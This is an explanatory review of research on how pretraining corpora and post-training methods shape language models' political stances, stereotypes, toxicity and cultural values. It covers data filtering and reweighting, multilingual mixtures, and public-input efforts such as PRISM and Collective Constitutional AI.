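With WildChat, the change was almost complete after 9% of the training steps. Neither dataset was meant to teach political opinions. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat makes models neutral because GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides. If so, one company's choices about its chatbot can spread to models made by others, including through datasets that ordinary users helped to create.

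Preference optimisation changed the stances much less when the researchers used two standard datasets. They call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them. On climate change, one method raised the share of supportive answers by 27 points, a larger rise than Alpaca had produced on immigration. Most changes were smaller, probably because the preferred and rejected answers in the datasets usually differed in length, tone or style, and seldom in the opinion they expressed.

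To test this explanation, the researchers created 9,453 pairs of answers, with one supporting a position and the other opposing it. Training the small Llama model to prefer the supportive answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, now raised support on immigration by 53 points. Another method, PPO, had almost no effect, probably because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. Preference training can therefore change a model's opinions, but only if the paired answers differ in opinion and the method lets the model move away from its starting point.

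*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found a different pattern in two models from the Olmo family. The chat version's preference for harmless options stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped during DPO, while the reasoning version's stayed near the base model's level throughout. The chat version's DPO data ranked answers to users, whereas the reasoning version's ranked strong and weak solutions to problems. Harmlessness is not a political stance, but the result fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation, since the content of the examples seems to matter more than which training step uses them.

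Liu and colleagues controlled the content directly. They used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then built 11 versions of the training data, in which the first group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained three base models on each version in five ways. To see which group a model agreed with, they calculated

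agreement = n₁/(n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers that match each group's majority. A score of 0.5 means that the model agrees with both groups equally.

The models exaggerated the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. For example, data with 70% Democratic answers might produce a model that sides with Democrats 80% of the time. The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities, so it did not come only from always choosing the likeliest answer. Post-training therefore does not simply reproduce its mixture, although the mixture formula predicts that an ideal predictor would. The effect mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first. On questions that the data did not cover, the models moved in the same direction but less far.

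The order of training also mattered. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data brought even a strongly partisan model back to about 0.5. DPO on balanced data barely changed such a model, and correcting it with DPO took data in which a clear majority of answers came from the other side. The original leaning in these experiments came from earlier fine-tuning, so the results don't show how easily a developer could remove one learned in pretraining from trillions of tokens of web text.

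### What a chatbot inherits from its base model

Other evidence shows that some differences between chatbots begin in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading reward models, which are existing language models that developers have trained further to score answers. Some were made from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma.

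The researchers gave each reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. They then used word lists from psychology to compare the scores for words about personal achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". Models made from Llama gave relatively higher scores to achievement words, and models made from Gemma to relationship words. In an earlier test of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons, the Llama version rated "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version "Love".

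The base models showed the same difference before any post-training. To see whether later training would remove it, the researchers trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. The gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Training on about 100,000 comparisons largely closed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but both still differed from Qwen. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that developer used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

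These experiments changed the base model while holding the preference data constant, so they are good evidence that the base model matters. But Llama and Gemma differ in architecture as well as training text, and Christian and colleagues did not identify any particular text that caused the difference. One-word answers about love and freedom are also very different from judgements about governments or ethnic groups.

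The evidence points more clearly to pretraining for stereotypes, since Yahia and colleagues found that scores rise early and then stay largely stable through post-training. Political leanings also appear before post-training, as the Olmo 3 base model's stances correlated at 0.92 with those in its main corpus. In the closest counterpart to Bladon and Bent's study, Waight and colleagues showed that adding Chinese state media before identical English fine-tuning can make the finished model's answers more favourable to China's government. However, the CROQ results suggest that post-training contributes to chatbots' focus on a few countries.

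Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of test. Sentence-pair tests measure the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, which suits base models but may miss a chatbot's refusals and warnings. Forced-choice questions suit chatbots, because post-training teaches them to answer questions. Researchers are therefore more likely to find a bias in the base model if they use sentence pairs, and in the chatbot if they use forced-choice questions.

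### How both stages could matter

A formula that Christian and colleagues use for an idealised form of reinforcement learning shows how the two stages can combine. The final probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

P_final(y | x) = P_start(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z

Here r is the reward model's score, β sets how much the score counts, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. For two competing answers, Z cancels out:

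final log-odds = starting log-odds + β × (difference in reward)

Suppose two base models start with log-odds of 0 and +1 in favour of a country, and the same post-training adds 2 to each, so the chatbots finish at +2 and +3. Post-training accounts for most of the final preference, but the difference between the chatbots comes entirely from pretraining. A researcher who compares each chatbot with its base model would therefore attribute the bias to post-training, while one who compares the two chatbots would attribute it to pretraining.

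If the reward model gives two answers the same score, the chatbot keeps its initial preference between them. This could explain why stereotype scores hardly change. Most post-training examples concern coding, homework and everyday requests, so few would reward a model for preferring one stereotyped sentence over another. By contrast, examples that reward a balanced tone on immigration could quickly change the answers on that topic.

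These results suggest that models form most of their associations with groups, countries and customs in pretraining, and that post-training then has a large influence on which of these associations appear in a chatbot's answers and how firmly it states them. This would reconcile the two sides, but none of the studies tested it directly.

One of Bladon and Bent's checks fits this account. They replaced the real countries with invented ones, and the Qwen chatbot favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, over "Bretherland", which sounds English. Post-training seems unlikely to have taught Qwen what Chinese place names sound like, so its preference probably relied on an association learned in pretraining. The check is imperfect because Zhaodong is a real city in north-eastern China.

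The account has limits too. The models in Liu and colleagues' experiment ranged from agreeing almost entirely with Republicans to agreeing almost entirely with Democrats, depending on the examples they received. So with enough examples on a subject, post-training can set an opinion and not just bring out an existing one. The formula also describes only reinforcement learning. Bhatia and colleagues found that, with standard datasets, supervised fine-tuning generally set a model's stances and preference optimisation changed them less.

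A direct test would start with two base models trained on different text and post-train each one separately on the same two datasets, producing four chatbots. If chatbots from the same base model gave the most similar answers about a conflict, that would support the case for pretraining, while greater similarity between those with the same post-training data would support Bladon and Bent. The test would need to include tasks that suit a base model, such as continuing a news report, so that the format alone could not explain a neutral result.

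## Does removing or adding a community's text reduce bias?

If models form most of their associations in pretraining, the obvious way to reduce bias is to change the pretraining text. A developer could remove a forum with a bad reputation, or increase the share of text from people who wrote little of the corpus. Few researchers can test this, because each change to the text requires training a new model from scratch.

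### Leaving out one source

DataDecide, a public collection of models, makes such a test possible. Its models have the same design, were each trained on 100 billion tokens, and differ only in their data recipes. Yahia and colleagues gave the two sentence-pair tests to 25 of them, each with about 1 billion weights. Several recipes start from Dolma 1.7, an open mix of web pages, Reddit posts, code and other sources. Others start from DCLM-Baseline, the web corpus produced by DataComp-LM's forum-based filter. The table gives the stereotype scores for some of the recipes.

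| Training text | Revised CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| Dolma 1.7 without code | 57.1% | 61.6% |
| 75% Dolma 1.7, 25% DCLM-Baseline | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% of each | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 25% Dolma 1.7, 75% DCLM-Baseline | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2% | 61.9% |

Removing Reddit barely changed the overall scores. It brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but the race scores moved in opposite directions, so whether it reduced racial bias depends on the test. Blending the two corpora didn't reliably produce a score between theirs. The blend with 75% DCLM-Baseline fell between them on the revised CrowS-Pairs but scored worse than either corpus alone on StereoSet.

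Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. Each recipe has only one model here, but the ten small Pythia models, which differ only in their random seeds, give an idea of the noise. Their scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points on the revised CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. If the DataDecide models vary as much, chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of at least about 3.4 points on CrowS-Pairs or 2.4 on StereoSet. The 75% blend, for example, scored only 1.6 points above DCLM-Baseline on StereoSet.

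Across all 25 recipes, the standard deviations were 1.77 and 1.14 points. Comparing variances suggests that random seeds alone could produce about half of the variation between recipes. This estimate is rough because the Pythia models are less than half the size of the others.

Filtering for educational text did lower the stereotype scores of one corpus, DCLM-Baseline. When developers kept only the tenth that a classifier rated most educational, the score on the revised CrowS-Pairs fell from 59.2% to 55.4%. With only the top 3%, it fell to 52.0%, the lowest of all the recipes. The StereoSet score fell too, but only to 60.0%. Educational filtering does not reliably lower the score, though. FineWeb-Edu, another corpus of educational web pages, scored a typical 57.2% on CrowS-Pairs. African American Language was also rarest in that corpus, so a developer who chose data by stereotype score alone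 could exclude a community's writing.

A filter's effect also depends on the corpus. Keeping only the top 10% of pages, as ranked by a copy of the forum-based filter, raised the revised CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for DCLM-Baseline.

The mixture formula suggests why removing a source has so little effect. Suppose a forum supplies 4% of the text on a topic, and 70% of its text answers "yes", compared with 60% of the rest. Removing the forum lowers the probability of "yes" from 60.4% to 60%. A removal matters only if the source dominates a topic or differs sharply from the rest, and large corpora often resemble each other, as Ceron and colleagues found for political stances.

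### What it costs to filter out toxic text

A developer can also keep every source and remove the hostile documents from each. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tested this on a 1.4-billion-weight model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained one copy on C4 and three on filtered versions, which left out documents that scored high on Perspective, a widely used program for rating the toxicity of online comments. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents.

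The filter reduced toxic output, as intended. The researchers had each model continue each of thousands of prompts 25 times and measured how often Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic. For toxic prompts, the strictest filter cut this rate from 87% to 41%. Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic.

Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text, and the effect varied by group. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with average penalties of 3.412 and 3.414 per token. Filtering raised the penalty more for sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering harmed its predictions of that text most. Tweets in African American Language were harder for the model to predict than tweets in White-aligned English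 even before filtering, and the gap widened afterwards. Part of the damage may come from having less text, since predictions about rare subjects probably worsen first when a corpus shrinks.

Perspective's own errors are another likely cause, because such programs often mistake a mention of a minority for an insult. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictest model's continuations that Perspective still rated as toxic. Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring continuations from the heavily filtered models to be harmless.

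But the filter can also benefit the people whose language it removes. When the prompts were tweets in African American Language, human raters scored the unfiltered model's continuations at 0.11 for toxicity and the filtered model's at 0.02, where 1 means every rater found every continuation toxic. Speakers of this language may therefore get fewer insults from a filtered chatbot, even though it understands them less well.

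Welbl and colleagues also left the training text unchanged and had a second classifier choose the least toxic of up to four continuations. This cut the figure for toxic prompts to 31%, lower than with the strictest training filter. It barely raised the prediction penalty for any group. However, the researchers warn that this measure is poor at detecting bias in such a method, because even a classifier that rejected every sentence about actresses would raise the penalty only slightly.

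### Different filters remove different people

Newer studies examine the filters without training a model on the filtered text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) took five samples of about 103,000 English web documents and looked up the people named in them on Wikidata, a public database. They sorted the people by gender and by origin, with "post-colonial" covering people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. For some of the filters, the table shows what share of the sentences naming each group was removed.

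| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's list of offensive words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Likeness to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. That is true of the first two filters, but the quality filters, which removed far more text overall, removed more text about men. Women made up about 21.5% of the people named before filtering. Based on the table's figures, the word list would reduce this share to about 21.2%, while the Reddit-based filter would raise it to about 24.7%. A study of toxicity filters alone can therefore get the direction of the overall change wrong.

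These counts also measure who is mentioned rather than who is writing. A filter may keep every article about women scientists and still discard most of what women post online.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to gender identity and world region. Its rates come from a set of sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Within that set, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier flagged 8.1% of the same sentences. The rates show how often each filter flags sentences about each group within this set, but they don't measure how much of the web's text about a group the filters remove.

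Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the filters' error rate on ordinary text may be lower.

### Adding 4chan to the corpus

Most people use a finished chatbot rather than a base model, so text that makes the base model worse could still be useful if it makes the chatbot better. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Harvard tested this with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They trained copies of OLMo-1B, an early relative of Olmo 3, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus 4chan posts, whose share ranged across the copies from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

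The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. In one, called steering, they found a direction in a model's internal numbers that separates toxic from harmless text, then shifted the numbers away from the toxic side while the model wrote. The table gives Perspective's average toxicity rating, from 0 to 100, for continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a test that includes hostile statements about 13 demographic groups.

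| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before any treatment and less toxic after every treatment. The difference was small for supervised fine-tuning and large for steering. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's, so the last row overstates the 4chan model's advantage. In a fairer comparison, between models with about the same damage, the 4chan model scored 8.2 with medium steering, still well below the clean model's 19.8 with strong steering.

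More 4chan was not always better. Steering worked best at 10%, and DPO at 10% to 15% depending on the test.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so it stores many of them as overlapping directions. The researchers measure the overlap of concept i with its closest neighbour:

entanglement of i = largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

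Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1, so the result is 0 if concept i overlaps with no other concept and 1 if it shares its direction with another. Suppose toxicity and slang have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 units away from slang, so a strong push ruins the model's informal writing. With an overlap of 0.2, the same push damages that writing much less.

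To see whether frequency affects the overlap, the team trained tiny transformers on artificial sequences with 12 concepts and only four dimensions to store them in. The overlap was highest for concepts that were rare in the training data, and fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of them. They could not measure the overlap directly in OLMo-1B, but simple classifiers trained on the model's internal numbers recognised toxic text slightly better after training with 25% 4chan data, by about one percentage point on average. This fits an earlier result from Welbl and colleagues, who trained a toxicity detector on their models' internal numbers. It scored 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the most filtered one.

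Li and colleagues' finding is about one kind of harm in a small model trained on at most 26 billion tokens, compared with trillions for current models. Toxicity is also unusually easy to recognise. Stereotypes expressed in ordinary words are harder for a model to avoid, and a border dispute has no agreed "non-toxic" side. The toxicity ratings came from Perspective, and Welbl and colleagues found that its high scores were unreliable after strong detoxification, so some of the improvement could come from the model avoiding words like "gay".

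The benefit also depends on someone applying the treatment, because anyone who downloads the base model gets the more toxic version. The 4chan data also contains hostile text about minorities, which can't replace text written by them.

### Giving a small group more weight

Removing text can only reduce a community's influence. To increase it, a developer can repeat a group's documents or sample them more often. Albalak and colleagues call this mixing. The weight for each group is

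weight = target share / actual share

Suppose a group wrote 2% of a corpus and the developer wants its text to make up 20%. The group's text gets a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10, and everyone else's gets 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. In practice, training might use each of the group's documents ten times as often as before.

The corpus does not gain any information this way. Survey researchers have the same problem when they give extra weight to the few young people who answered a poll, and they measure the cost as an effective sample size:

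effective share of the sample = 1 / Σ (target share² / actual share)

In the example, this is 1/(0.20²/0.02 + 0.80²/0.98) = 1/(2 + 0.65), or about 38%. If the corpus has a million documents, averages from the reweighted version are about as reliable as averages from 377,000 equally weighted documents. Reliability falls steeply as the target share rises.

| Target share for a group with 2% | Weight of its text | Weight of all other text | Effective sample |
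|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.97 | 96% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.92 | 75% |
| 20% | 10 | 0.82 | 38% |
| 50% | 25 | 0.51 | 8% |

The formula describes the precision of an average, but a language model learns much more than averages, so the 38% is a warning and not a forecast of the model's quality. Reaching 20% by discarding other people's text would lose even more, because the developer would have to throw away nine tenths of the corpus.

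Repeating a group's text can lead a model to copy it. The partisan Twitter models, which were trained on every tweet ten times, mostly repeated their training text word for word. Giving a group's text a high weight also magnifies any flaws in the sample. If a developer repeated the documents that a classifier labels as African American Language ten times, the model would also be trained on ten times as many song lyrics and advertisers' imitations of the dialect.

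Even giving a community's text a large weight may not change what users see. In the earlier example about banning cars, a chatbot that always picks the most likely answer would still say yes to everybody if community B's share of the text rose from 2% to 20%.

The calculation also leaves open what the target should be, which depends on the reference population the developer chooses.

### Many sources can share the same authors

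Adding sources can broaden a corpus without any weighting, but only if the sources differ. If 20 news sites reprint the same agency's reports, each site after the first adds documents but no new reporters.

Sources can also err in the same direction without copying each other. If k equally large sources depart from the reference population in ways that have an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

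k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Twenty sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.9. However many more the developer adds, the total can never reach more than 2, while five unrelated sources count as five.

Real corpora contain several kinds of hidden repetition. Most of the Chinese documents that matched state media came from websites not known to be government or news sites, so counting each website as a separate source would greatly overstate how independent the documents are. The machine-written questions in Olmo 3's midtraining data are officially a new source, but they draw on Reddit and Wikipedia, whose communities are already in the corpus.

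Albalak and colleagues describe methods meant to increase diversity by removing documents that are too similar to others. These methods are good at finding copies, but they are less likely to help when two programmers of the same age and nationality independently post the same opinion, because the wording differs and nothing in the text identifies the writers. A single forum with members from 50 countries may therefore add more breadth than 50 websites from one country.

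### Adding languages

Text in another language usually brings in new authors. Developers have worried that it also makes a model worse, because many languages share a limited number of weights. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* by training models with 1.1 and 3 billion weights on different mixtures of languages.

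In one experiment with 30 languages, researchers kept the training data at 100 billion tokens and raised the share of English. Models predicted the other languages about equally well until English reached roughly 40%, and then got worse. In a second version, the researchers kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English. The models then predicted those languages no worse, even when English reached 60%. So a model's command of a language depends mainly on how much text it gets in that language, and much less on that language's share of the corpus.

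Foroutan and colleagues also increased the number of languages from 25 to 400 while keeping English at 40% of the text. When each of the other languages had its natural share of the remaining text, performance hardly changed. With temperature sampling, the models became slightly worse at predicting the established languages as the number of languages grew. This common way of rebalancing languages raises each language's share to the power 1/τ and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. With the study's τ of 3.3, a language with 100 times as much text as another gets only about four times the weight. The researchers blame the poor quality of the text in very small languages, which temperature sampling repeats many times. They recommend collecting and cleaning more text in those languages.

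These experiments measured prediction and general benchmarks, not customs or opinions, which may respond differently to changes in the training data. Under the mixture formula, adding English text while keeping all the Swahili text might leave a model's Swahili intact but still make its assumptions more American when a question doesn't indicate the country.

Adding text from a related language could have a similar side effect. The researchers found that Russian text helped with Slavic languages about as much as English did, and slightly more when those languages had very little text of their own. A combination of English and Russian worked best. The easiest way for a developer to improve the Ukrainian of a model built for Ukraine might therefore involve adding a lot of Russian text, along with whatever that text implies about the war. The study did not test for this side effect.

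The best-documented attempt at wide coverage is Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre. The first version, released in 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team continued training it on a new mixture of data. A quality filter now keeps the top tenth of web documents in each of the 100 languages with the most text, so Telugu pages are ranked only against other Telugu pages. The previous filter covered 20 languages. For languages with less text, the team takes a 10% sample.

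English still dominates. Nearly half of the text in the first two stages (47.5%) is an educational selection from the DataComp-LM corpus, so the Reddit forum behind that corpus's filter also influences this Swiss model. The two large multilingual collections supply about 29% of the text in those stages and 18% in the last one, where mathematics and code make up a larger share. The team also added a general source only if it improved results on a standard set of tests in a small trial, so a collection that taught the model about village customs without raising those scores would not qualify.

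It is hard to tell from the first version's results whether so many languages gave it more cultural knowledge. *Apertus* (2025) compares it with other open models, including OLMo 2, whose training data is mostly English. The scores are percentages.

| Model | INCLUDE (44 languages) | CulturalBench | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 54.8 | 55.2 | 72.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.8 | 69.5 | 73.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 57.0 | 58.1 | 75.0 |
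| OLMo 2 32B | 50.6 | 74.8 | 79.4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 27.6 | 65.7 | 24.4 |

Apertus did much better than OLMo 2 on INCLUDE, which uses regional exam questions in their original languages. OLMo 2 did better on CulturalBench, which asks in English about customs around the world, and slightly better on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge. These results may mean that English text contains a lot of information about other cultures, and that a model needs text in other languages mainly to answer in those languages.

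But CulturalBench scores may partly reflect familiarity with the test's format. SmolLM2, a tiny model trained mostly on English, beat the 70-billion-weight Apertus on CulturalBench while doing about as well as guessing on BLEnD. It is unlikely to know more than Apertus about the world's customs. The newer 8B version of Apertus leads fully open models of its size on cultural tests, according to Xu and colleagues. However, the team changed the data, the filter and all of post-training at once, and added images and sound, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the wider range of languages.

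## Can a wider range of contributors make answers fairer?

Rebalancing a pretraining corpus can't add text that a community never wrote, but developers can recruit new people to judge answers or write rules for post-training. Several teams have tried this, and each first had to decide whose views the chatbot should reflect.

### Choosing a target

Suppose a tourist in Tokyo asks a chatbot, in French, how much to tip in a restaurant. The answer depends on which group the developer has in mind.

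| Target | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| The world's population | Little or nothing, since tipping is uncommon in China and modest in India |
| The product's users | About 20%, if most of them are American |
| Speakers of the language | A few coins in France, but 15% or more in Quebec |
| The community the question concerns | Nothing, because restaurants in Japan don't expect tips |

An average of these answers, perhaps 8%, would be wrong almost everywhere. For tipping, the last target is best, because a tip should follow the custom where the customer is eating.

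For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries what good answers to sensitive questions should contain. One question was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the chatbot to avoid religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. People in rural Senegal know the practice better than an international panel does, but husbands and wives there may disagree about it, so choosing that community would still leave open whose views within it should count.

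### What should a chatbot do when people disagree?

One option is to match a chatbot's answers to the opinions of a population, so that if 60% of people support a policy, 60% of its answers about that policy do too. But the chatbot would then also reproduce the population's prejudices. If a third of the public distrusts a minority, a third of the chatbot's answers about that minority would express distrust.

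A chatbot could instead present several views and let the user decide. This avoids taking sides, but someone still has to choose which views are reasonable enough to include, and that choice can also be biased. Such answers also get long. Hitzig and colleagues note that an answer meeting every criterion their participants suggested could be too long to be useful.

Adapting to the user would solve that problem, since a chatbot could give a Catholic and an atheist different advice about a funeral. But the chatbot has to guess what the user believes, often from their nationality or religion, and the guess may be a stereotype. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the same technique could produce propaganda tailored to a region.

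Finally, a chatbot could follow expert evidence regardless of public opinion, but evidence settles only the factual part of a question. Economists can estimate how a carbon tax would affect emissions and heating bills, but those estimates don't determine how large a cut in emissions would justify a colder winter for a poor household.

A developer can combine these approaches, so that the chatbot relies on evidence for questions about vaccines, follows local custom on tipping and presents several views on abortion. Someone then has to decide which approach suits each question, and people disagree about which questions have a factual answer.

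### How the choice of raters changes the winner

PRISM, a dataset released in 2024, shows how much can depend on who rates the answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person first completed a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community.

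Up to four models replied to each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. An anonymous identifier links the ratings to the survey, so other researchers can check whether, for example, older and younger people prefer different models. The dataset has 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

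The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Relative to the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 placed four places lower among Americans, the smallest Llama 2 chatbot seven places lower among raters in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher among raters in Africa. The ranking also changed with the subject. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

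Some of this movement is probably due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, they found it hard to tell the ten leading models apart. But people's tastes also seem to differ, and not only because they ask about different things. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants, for example, asked almost the same question about whether God exists, and differences in preferences persisted even when questions matched this closely.

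Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. They drew a panel, found the model it rated highest on average, and checked how other participants had rated that model. In the American sample, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people did slightly better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white.

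No model was the first choice of a majority. The most popular one in the American sample was the participant's first choice 45% of the time when it appeared, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four replies.

PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) is much larger, with 23,404 participants and 28 models, but it recruited only in Britain and the United States.

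### Raters can choose only from the answers they see

Recruiting more varied raters achieves little if the answers they compare are all alike. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that mentions their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If a religious rater is shown four secular replies, they have to pick one of them, and the model never learns what that rater wanted.

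*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that people in the same country often prefer replies that reflect different values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies written to reflect different values, using the same two axes as the map on which Tao and colleagues placed OpenAI's models. In every country, people's choices were spread widely across both axes.

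The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter of the chart, and they matched only 41% of people's scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. When a model wrote four replies independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time.

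A simple remedy is to ask a model for several replies together and tell it to make them represent diverse values. When the researchers asked one model for four replies this way, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, although the instruction never mentioned tradition.

To test whether this helps training, they had GPT-4o play a rater who always preferred answers reflecting one kind of value, such as tradition. They fine-tuned models on its choices and compared them with the originals. Fine-tuning on PRISM's replies, which came from 21 different models, barely changed the answers. Models fine-tuned on the more varied replies from a single model won about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged the final comparisons, so the experiment shows that models can learn these preferences, but not that real people with such values would like the results.

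The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement among them. OpenAssistant's volunteers could avoid the problem by writing their own answers, but most of those who answered its survey were young men.

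### Asking the public to write the rules

People can say how a chatbot should behave in general instead of rating its answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method makes this possible. The developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. A model revises its own answers to fit the principles, then judges which of two answers fits them better. The developer uses the results to train the model.

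In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 American adults propose and vote on principles. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers could not balance it by race, and they excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. After removing duplicates and unusable suggestions, they were left with 275 statements with 38,252 votes.

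*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that such a process is a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues tried to limit this problem. A program sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

They kept statements that scored above about 0.72. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. A statement with 99% support in A and 60% in B also has 86% support overall, but it scores 0.59 and fails. The formula gives group B something close to a veto, but it offers no such protection to a small minority, such as wheelchair users or Sikhs, whose members are spread across both groups.

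About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge.

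However, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points worse at matching the opinions of every American political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, which survey respondents rarely do. Following the public's rules can therefore make a chatbot's answers less like the public's. The participants apparently wanted an impartial assistant more than one that shared their politics. They also wanted it to respect evidence. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, their model explained why it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

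OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with the same international participants as *CoVal*. They ranked four answers to each prompt, and a model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its chatbots. The rankings matched about 80% of the time, and most disagreements involved political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the rules reflect participants' preferences, because the model had already been trained on human preferences and its rankings could match theirs for that reason. Another limitation is that all participants had to be able to read English.

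Hitzig and colleagues tested how well the participants' written criteria predict people's choices between two answers. The criteria matched three quarters of the crowd's combined preferences, but only a little over 60% of individual choices, where guessing would get 50%. Criteria that describe a crowd fairly well can therefore still predict a single member's choices poorly. The shorter version that leaves out conflicting criteria also tends to reflect the dominant views.

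The two exercises gave the public different amounts of power. In the American one, votes determined which principles the model learned, although researchers removed, merged and reworded statements. OpenAI's staff decided which of the participants' preferences to adopt, and did not check the final proposals with the participants. Results can also depend on when organisers consult the public. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.

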